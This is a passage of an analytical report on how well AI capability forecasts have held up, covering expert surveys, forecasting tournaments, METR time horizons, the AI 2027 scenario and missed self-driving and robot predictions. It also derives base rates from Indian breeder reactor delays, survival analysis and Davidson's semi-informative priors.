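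Earlier surveys had problems with their samples. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 people in a well-known 2012–13 survey were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on general-purpose AI. The median date in that survey was 2040, and the conference-goers gave the earliest dates, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Grace's surveys drew on a much broader group, although only 15 per cent of those invited in 2023 replied.

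The 2016 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2025. That date has passed without it, which should happen nine times in ten if the forecast was sound. The forecasts for narrower tasks on the researchers' list are more informative. The 2016 dates below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2023 dates from Grace and colleagues.

| Task | Forecast made | 50% date | Outcome by December 2026 |
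|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Done by 2023 |
| Do a truck driver's whole job | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Research and write a paper fit for a top machine-learning conference | 2023 | 2042 | Not yet due |
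| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Largely done in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Done in September 2026 |

The last row is the largest miss. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve one, or another problem of similar standing, within 27 years. On 8 September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

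The survey question required a solution "without more input from humans", and whether the result met this condition is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If Buckmaster is right, the strict version of the task might still be open, but the forecast would look only slightly better, because the agents did most of what the respondents had forecast for the 2050s. The survey also counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so the task may have become feasible before the announcement, which would make the forecast's error larger.

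The theorem-proving task has a similar gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the result. But the task required the machine to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and most of the celebrated results answer questions posed by people.

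The respondents got the order of events wrong as well as the dates. In 2023 they expected robots to fold laundry within ten years, but thought machines would take more than twenty to produce publishable mathematics. When asked which occupation would be among the last that could be automated, they named computing and mathematical jobs most often.

### Tournaments and panels

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published forecasts that he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with known answers, for each June from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, the best system at the time scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected 13 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025, which Steinhardt thought was fast. Google's Minerva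 model reached 50 per cent at the end of June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

The other three forecasts for June 2022 were closer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the forecasters expected 57 per cent and the best model scored 68. On recognising actions in videos, they expected 73 per cent and the result was 75. On recognising images altered to fool the system, they expected 70 per cent and the result was 67, the only one of the four where progress was slower than forecast.

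The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. The others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the answers to 38 short-term questions were known by mid-2025. Four of these questions concerned AI performance, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

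| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The specialists' median year for the olympiad gold was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. An event with an 8.6 per cent chance should happen about one time in twelve, so a single surprise of that size proves little. Four surprises in the same direction look worse, but they are closer to one large error than to four, since they happened largely because language models improved faster than either group expected.

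The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. So their low AI forecasts did not come from general pessimism about new technology.

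Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The institute also found no relation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the short-term results do little to show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

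The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about AI progress in 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The median respondent expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents who expected this by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups agree about the next year's benchmarks but disagree about what high scores will lead to.

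In June 2025 the institute started a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its first three rounds. One early question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. A quarter of the experts put the chance of this by 2040 at 30 per cent or less, and another quarter at 81 per cent or more. Some of the more confident experts cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. A different company solved one first, about fourteen years before 2040.

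The panel's programming forecasts went out of date even sooner. The median expert expected the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The problems change every quarter, so later scores could be lower.

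The panel nevertheless expects general AI much later than these misses might suggest. In April and May 2026, it forecast whether and when an AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

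The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen this century. An overall probability of 50 per cent corresponds to a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The experts' conditional distribution reaches 50 per cent in 2050 and 75 per cent in 2065, so the overall median is about 2057, ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for machines that can do every task, including physical ones. Part of the difference may come from the requirement that most of the panel agree, which could take years after the system exists.

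### METR's time horizons

Forecasters now argue most about a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software. It also pays skilled people to do the same tasks and records how long they take. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI runs.

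METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, which makes b about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 about a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task. These figures are averages, and results varied sharply between tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

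| Reported | Best model measured | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour | About 15 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Over 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| November 2026 | Public models, on new tasks | Up to 27 hours | |

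When METR published the measure in March 2025, time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend from one hour gives about seven hours in November 2026. Models passed seven hours around the start of 2026, roughly ten months early. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. An early-2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and expected it to slow back to seven months by the end of the year, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November.

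On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance that it would be above 40. By 5 March the best estimate was already 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast seemed much too conservative. But METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original median. The two numbers come from different sets of tasks, and the new tasks are harder, so the match may be partly luck.

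The expert panel did worse on the same measure. In spring 2026, when the best 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The horizons are much less certain than the trend. The estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, the doubling time could be wrong too, and only METR has the data to check.

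Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different problem, based on data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For an AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while growing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes far more. An exponential trend that includes the early models mixes easy doublings with hard ones. If anything, this makes the fast growth since 2025 more impressive, because all of it came above 30 minutes.

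### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and build AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year. Most of its authors gave later dates as their personal medians, but the scenario included numbers that people could check early.

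AI progress fell short of the scenario in the first checks. The scenario predicted that AI would fix 85 per cent of the software bugs in a benchmark called SWE-bench by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached about 75 per cent that month, as forum users noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). They also noted that the scenario's fastest curve put the 80 per cent time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. But the best measured figure was an hour and a half in April 2026. At the end of 2025, the group moved its main dates into the early 2030s.

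The forecasts then moved earlier again. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, gave a 50 per cent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the whole group now thought this would probably happen in 2027. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

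The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI. Assigning 80 per cent of a doubling to AI gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times the old pace. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

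The new date therefore depends heavily on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, which by the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of that evidence could be read in several ways. Lifland and colleagues checked the date with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but some of these rely on companies' reports of their own productivity.

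Two large revisions in opposite directions within a year suggest that the group's ranges were too narrow, whichever date proves right.

### Cars, radiologists and robots

Companies and well-known researchers made most of the forecasts whose dates passed before the capability arrived, and almost all of those forecasts were for AI that had to work in the physical world or inside an existing profession.

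| Made | Who | Forecast or promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Abandoned |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| November 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI does better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Partly met |
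| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in large cities | 2019 | Missed, then abandoned in 2024 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million driverless taxis | 2020 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Several thousand humanoid robots doing useful work | End of 2025 | Missed |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Missed outside some AI companies |

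Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by April 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in a handful of American cities. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. General Motors had promised its own driverless service at commercial scale, but it stopped funding the project in December 2024. Its forecast was only a year off if it is judged by when any company first ran a driverless taxi service. Lyft set a much higher bar by forecasting that driverless cars would provide most of its rides, and its date was not close.

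Many of these dates were also targets. Car companies in 2016 wanted to impress investors and recruit engineers, just as the DAE wanted to defend its budgets. Academic researchers had less reason to exaggerate, and those surveyed in 2016 forecast self-driving trucks by 2027, much later than the companies' dates for cars. The survey's date may still be too early for a machine that can do a truck driver's whole job. Aurora began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, but only on a fixed motorway route.

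Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, said in Toronto in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better within five years, though "it might be ten". AI programs did become good at finding particular problems in scans, and American regulators have authorised hundreds of them, but the number of radiologists still rose. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 55 per cent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Each program typically looks for a few conditions in one kind of image, whereas a radiologist also decides which scan to order, compares it with the patient's history, and talks to the surgeon. In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

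Household robots are a rare case in which independent researchers were clearly too optimistic. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry at a shop employee's speed by about 2022, but respondents to the 2023 survey still placed this in the future. Robots have since folded clothes in many demonstrations, usually more slowly than a person. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Musk acknowledged in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robots were not yet doing a significant amount of work in the company's factories.

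Amodei's forecast about code is the exception in this group because it concerned work done entirely on computers. AI was writing far less than 90 per cent of the world's code by September 2025. The forecast came true late, and first at the leading AI companies, where AI was writing most of the code by late 2026.

### From a demonstration to ordinary work

Most of the milestones that AI reached earlier than forecast were tests. A laboratory needs to succeed only once to win an olympiad gold medal or solve a Millennium Prize problem, and it can use as much computing power as it likes on the attempt. A person or a program can then check the answer. An employer needs the machine to succeed nearly every time, on tasks that nobody has specified precisely, for less than a worker's wage.

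METR's November update tried to measure part of this difference by including open-ended AI research tasks, such as designing a new evaluation. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

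OpenAI's newest models show the same contrast between benchmark scores and real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including GPT-6 Astra's successor, met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of an employee when given real tasks from the group. Two of the six lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The tasks come from one small organisation, and its standard may be demanding.

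*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths from inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's trend implies for the same models. At 80 per cent reliability, the trend's horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Horizons from the curve in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long in both cases. Naam converted the scores from Epoch's index instead of using METR's own measurements, which adds error of unknown size.

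A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, they would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half, and the gap would hardly matter to a ten-year forecast. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. This suggests the gap is widening, so a forecaster can't convert one date into the other by adding a fixed delay. But four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and companies may have moved their staff onto harder tasks as the models improved.

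Adoption does not always lag behind forecasts. Forecasters were about right on the 2025 benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue, and more than a billion people were using AI by late 2026. Chatbots reach new users through phones they already own, much as solar panels go onto existing roofs. By contrast, a driverless taxi service has to map each city and get its regulators' approval, and a hospital that buys software for reading scans still needs someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

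## Calculating a base rate from these cases

India's two breeders took about three times as long as promised, while solar power took about a third of the time the IEA projected. Adjusting a ten-year forecast by the breeder record gives about 30 years, and adjusting it by the solar record gives about three. A base rate drawn from these cases therefore depends heavily on which ones are included, how they are weighted, and how unfinished projects are counted.

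### Stretch factors for the two Indian breeders

The DAE expected the FBTR to take 5 years from its approval in 1971, but the reactor took 14 to go critical, a stretch factor of 2.8. The PFBR took 258 months from the start of construction to first criticality instead of the planned 71, a factor of 3.6. According to a 1990 press report that Cochran and colleagues cite, the PFBR would be on line by 2000. Counting from that report, the wait was 36 years instead of 10, also a factor of 3.6.

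| Reactor | Counted from | Promised for | Milestone reached | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBTR | Budget approval, 1971 | 1976 | First criticality, 1985 | 2.8 |
| FBTR | Budget approval, 1971 | 1976 | Steam generator running, 1993 | 4.4 |
| FBTR | Budget approval, 1971 | 1976 | Rated power, 2022 | 10 |
| PFBR | Press report, 1990 | 2000 | First criticality, 2026 | 3.6 |
| PFBR | IGCAR schedule, 2000 | 2009 | First criticality, 2026 | 2.9 |
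| PFBR | Government approval, September 2003 | September 2010 | First criticality, April 2026 | 3.2 |
| PFBR | Start of construction, October 2004 | September 2010 | First criticality, April 2026 | 3.6 |
| PFBR | Start of construction, October 2004 | September 2010 | Commissioning, if it comes in March 2027 | 3.8 |
| PFBR | IGCAR director, 2005 | March 2009 | First criticality, April 2026 | 5 to 6 |

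The choice of milestone matters most for the FBTR, which went critical long before it could do everything its builders had planned. For the PFBR, the starting date matters more. The government set the September 2010 deadline when it approved the project in 2003, so 3.2, which counts from approval, is the stricter figure. Counting from the start of construction gives 3.6 because work began a year late and the deadline did not change.

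The stretch factors are much larger if they include the twenty dates that officials gave for the PFBR from February 2010 to April 2025, most of which come from The India Forum. These twenty factors range from 1.1 to 140 when measured to first criticality, which is generous to the officials because many of their promises were for commissioning. The median is 7.6 and the mean is about 17, of which 7 comes from the minister's one-month promise of August 2014.

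The twenty dates are not twenty pieces of evidence, because a single event, the chain reaction of April 2026, settled all of them. If the reactor had started in 2020 instead, every factor for the earlier promises would have been smaller. Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent cases a group of related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between them, which is 0 for unrelated cases and 1 for cases that always move together. Twenty promises with a correlation of 0.9 count as 1.1 independent cases. The FBTR and the PFBR are less closely related, since construction of the second began nineteen years after the first went critical, but the same department planned both. With a correlation of 0.5, the two reactors would count as 1.3 cases. These correlations are guesses, but with any plausible values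 the Indian record counts as little more than one case.

### Forecasts that came true early

The IEA's four solar projections have stretch factors of about 0.3. They too count as little more than one case, because the agency hardly changed its projected trend from one edition to the next.

AI also reached some mathematical milestones earlier than forecast. It reached about the forecast score on the MATH benchmark after 10 months instead of 46, a factor of about 0.2. Specialists in the 2022 tournament expected AI to win an olympiad gold medal in 2030, and it did so in 2025, a factor of about 0.4. The median forecast in the 2023 survey was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, and it took less than three, a factor of about 0.1.

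An early arrival is weaker evidence of error when the forecast was a median, because half of a careful forecaster's medians should come true early. Three early arrivals in a row, each with a factor of 0.4 or less, look like more than bad luck, but improvements in the same kind of language model contributed to all three, so they are not independent.

### Projects that never finished

A project with no completion date has no stretch factor, so an ordinary average leaves it out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They use survival analysis, a set of methods for waiting times, most often the version that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier described in the 1950s. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* gives three common reasons for an incomplete observation: researchers lose contact with a participant, something else intervenes, or too little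 time has passed. Something else intervened at Clinch River when Congress cut off its funding. Too little time has passed for India's next breeders, and perhaps for the fusion power that Bhabha forecast in 1955.

The Kaplan–Meier method puts the cases in order of waiting time and works along the list. At each completion it counts the cases still "at risk", meaning those that had neither finished nor dropped out by then. It multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of those cases that did not finish at that point:

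share still waiting = product of (1 − d / n) over all completions so far

Here d is the number of cases finishing at that point and n is the number at risk. A censored case counts as at risk until its record stops, and it never counts as a completion. *Playtime Measurement with Survival Analysis* (2017) uses the method to estimate how long people keep playing a video game. The record of one of its ten players stops after 0.79 hours. This player never counts as having quit, but n is one lower when the next player quits, at 1.85 hours.

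The same steps work with stretch factors instead of hours. The table applies them to eight breeder projects that had a promised date, counting in whole years where the promise gave only a year.

| Stretch factor | Project | Outcome | At risk | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | China's second CFR-600 | Probably started, 2026 | 8 | 88% |
| At least 1.5 | India's next five breeders, as one case | Unbuilt in 2026 | 7 | 88% |
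| At least 1.6 | Clinch River | Cancelled, 1983 | 6 | 88% |
| 2.0 | Britain's Prototype Fast Reactor | Started, 1974 | 5 | 70% |
| 2.1 | America's Fast Flux Test Facility | In service, 1982 | 4 | 53% |
| 2.8 | FBTR | Started, 1985 | 3 | 35% |
| 3.6 | PFBR | Started, 2026 | 2 | 18% |
| 3.8 | BN-800 | Started, 2014 | 1 | 0% |

The Kaplan–Meier median is 2.8, the factor by which an estimated half of the projects had finished. The median of the six finished projects alone is about 2.5. Including the two unfinished projects raises the estimate only modestly because there are so few of them and their records stop early. The sample is also not random. It omits France's Phénix, which was built in under five years, and including such reactors would probably lower the figure.

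The method assumes that a censored project would have gone on to finish at about the same rate as the others. That is reasonable for a project still under way when the data end, but doubtful for a cancelled one. According to the IAEA, Germany's SNR-300 was complete but never went into operation, so waiting longer would not have produced a start date. If Clinch River counts as a project that would never have finished, the median stays at 2.8, but the share still waiting levels off at 15 per cent instead of falling to zero. A forecaster needs both the median, for how late a technology tends to be, and the remaining share, for the chance that it never arrives.

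*The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization* (Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues, 2016) applied a related method to a larger sample of 709 reactors whose construction began between 1951 and 2013. It treated the 55 still under construction at the end of 2013 as censored. After allowing for size, region, year and other differences, the 14 fast breeders in the data were about 13 per cent as likely as boiling-water reactors to join the grid in any given month. With so few breeders, the true figure could be from 6 to 29 per cent.

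These results measure construction time, and a reactor can be slow without being late if its planners expected it to be slow. But they show what else affects the Indian factors. Reactors took longer to build in poorer countries and as the decades passed, as Thurner, Mittermeier and Küchenhoff (2014) had also found in *How long does it take to build a nuclear power plant?*. A planner who based a schedule on older reactors would have been too optimistic because of this trend alone.

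### Correcting a forecast for 2036

If someone predicts in December 2026 that AI will have a certain capability in December 2036, the promised wait is ten years. Multiplying that by the PFBR's factor of 3.6 gives 36 years, which moves the date to 2062. A factor of 1 leaves the date at 2036, and solar's factor of 0.3 brings it forward to the end of 2029.

A forecaster who can't tell which record applies can weight each one and average the factors. The ordinary mean gives the late cases more influence than the geometric mean does.

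| Weight on 3.6 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 0.3 | Date from geometric mean | Date from ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 2051 | 2057 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 2043 | 2051 |
| One third | One third | One third | 2037 | 2043 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 2033 | 2037 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 2031 | 2033 |

The answer ranges from 2031 to 2057 depending on the row used, and the calculation gives no basis for choosing one. Equal weighting still depends on the choice of records, which here were one late, one punctual and one early. A second late record would have made the date later. An average can also hide what the forecaster believes. With 60 per cent on the Indian factor, the geometric mean is 2043, a year that none of the three records points to. Reporting a 60 per cent chance of something like 2062 and a 20 per cent chance of each of the other two dates is more honest.

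Mullins's 435 scored forecasts are a less hand-picked sample. About 35 per cent of them were within 30 per cent of the predicted wait, and the events that did happen were as likely to come early as late. If stretch factors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1, and 35 per cent of them fall between 0.7 and 1.3, the middle 80 per cent run from about 0.4 to 2.4. The ten-year forecast then keeps its median of 2036, with a range from 2031 to 2050. The upper end is probably too early, because many of the failed forecasts were for things that had still not happened.

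Applying a factor of 3.6 also assumes that the AI forecaster shares the DAE's bias towards early dates. An outsider who gives a median of 2036 thinks the capability is as likely to arrive after 2036 as before it, and may already have allowed for the usual delays. If that median is sound, moving it to 2062 makes the forecast worse. The correction is better suited to a company's promise about its own product, though the factor would still come from a different industry.

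The ratio may not hold over longer waits either. Multiplying a thirty-year forecast by the PFBR's ratio of 3.6 gives 108 years, or a date of 2134. Adding the reactor's delay of about fifteen and a half years instead gives 2072. For a ten-year forecast, the two methods differ by only ten years, 2062 against 2052. Mullins found that errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, which favours multiplying, but the PFBR's own factors varied widely. They were 27 or more for the three promises made up to five months ahead, and between 1.8 and 8.8 for those made 21 to 36 months ahead.

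### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) calculated a base rate for AI without relying on anyone's promises. Davidson asked what someone should expect if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since the field began in 1956 and that it had not yet succeeded. Success meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

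The calculation starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (n + 2). After 64 years without AGI up to 2020, that is 1 in 66, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 about 20 per cent. But the rule would also have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years, which is absurdly high for an ambitious project.

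Davidson therefore replaced the 50 per cent with a much lower first-year chance of 1 in N. In the simplest version:

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

chance of success within the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's preferred value for N is about 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent. Six more years have since passed without AGI, so at the end of 2026 there are 70 failures and 10 years to go, and the chance falls to 10/379, or 2.6 per cent. The chance is 5.6 per cent if N is 100 and 0.9 per cent if N is 1,000.

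The PFBR's builders expected to need about six years. Setting N to 7 matches this by giving an even chance of success within six years. In October 2010, after six years without success, the formula would have given a median further wait of 12 years, to 2022. The director of IGCAR was then promising the reactor for September 2011. The formula's date was three and a half years too early, and the director's was more than fourteen. The formula did better because its expected wait grew with each year of failure, while officials kept predicting a wait of about a year.

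Davidson based the value of N on four reference classes. Eleven major technologies that scientific fields had set out to build took a median of 75 years, which would suggest an N of 76. But the list contains only successes, the same flaw as averaging only finished reactors, and Davidson's more cautious estimate of 300 allows for this. Davidson counted perhaps two transformative technologies in history, which suggests an N above 130. The possible inventions that scientists were pursuing in 2020 suggest an N above 100, since a lower value would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Notable mathematical conjectures gave an N of about 170, based on data from before AI systems began proving important theorems. Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and combined them by judgment, so the weights are as debatable as those in the table of AI dates.

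Years are also a crude measure of effort. Davidson tried counting each 1 per cent increase in total research time as a trial, and then each 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. The chance of AGI by then rose from 4 per cent to 8 per cent using research time and 15 per cent using computing power. Davidson gave each of the three versions a weight of 30 per cent and put 10 per cent on AGI being impossible, for an overall chance of about 8 per cent. Other choices that Davidson found plausible gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) reports that the median date in the combined distribution is later than 2100.

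These figures are far below the two-thirds chance by 2036 that comes from weighting the three records equally. They differ because the stretch-factor method starts from a forecast and assumes the forecaster knew something about the technology, while Davidson's method deliberately excludes any evidence of how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the method's near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far from general ability. Since then AI has repeatedly beaten forecasts in mathematics and programming, so the omission now probably makes them too low.

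## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Predicted AI dates are likely to slip as badly as the PFBR's only where the causes are similar. The table compares nine features. "Less" in the last column is a reason to predict an earlier AI date than the breeder record suggests.

| Feature | India's breeders | AI | Delay compared with breeders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | The builder, defending a budget | Companies raising money, and many outsiders | Similar for companies' dates, less for outsiders' |
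| Attempts | One plant at a time | Many experiments at several companies | Less |
| Time from trial to result | Months or years | Minutes to months for software | Less |
| Money | Fairly steady | Growing very fast | Less while the growth lasts |
| Goal | A chain reaction, then electricity | Definitions differ and change | Harder to measure |
| Order of work | Each stage waits for the one before | Overlaps in software, queues in construction | Similar for construction |
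| Physical hazard | Governs every step | Small for most software | Less, barring a serious accident |
| Rival | Cheap uranium | None as strong so far | Less risk of losing its purpose |
| Effect on its own progress | Old breeders fuel new ones, slowly | AI helps with AI research | Less, by a disputed amount |

### Forecasters and their incentives

The officials who forecast when the PFBR would be finished also needed money to build it, and the heads of AI companies are in much the same position. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes a January 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Amodei added that building it would cost at least tens of billions of dollars. A company can raise that much only from people who believe its forecast.

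Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, observed that people inside the AI industry typically expect far faster progress than people outside it. Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, expected remote work to be fully automated in about 20 years. The economist William Nordhaus thought AI that could surpass people might be more than a century away.

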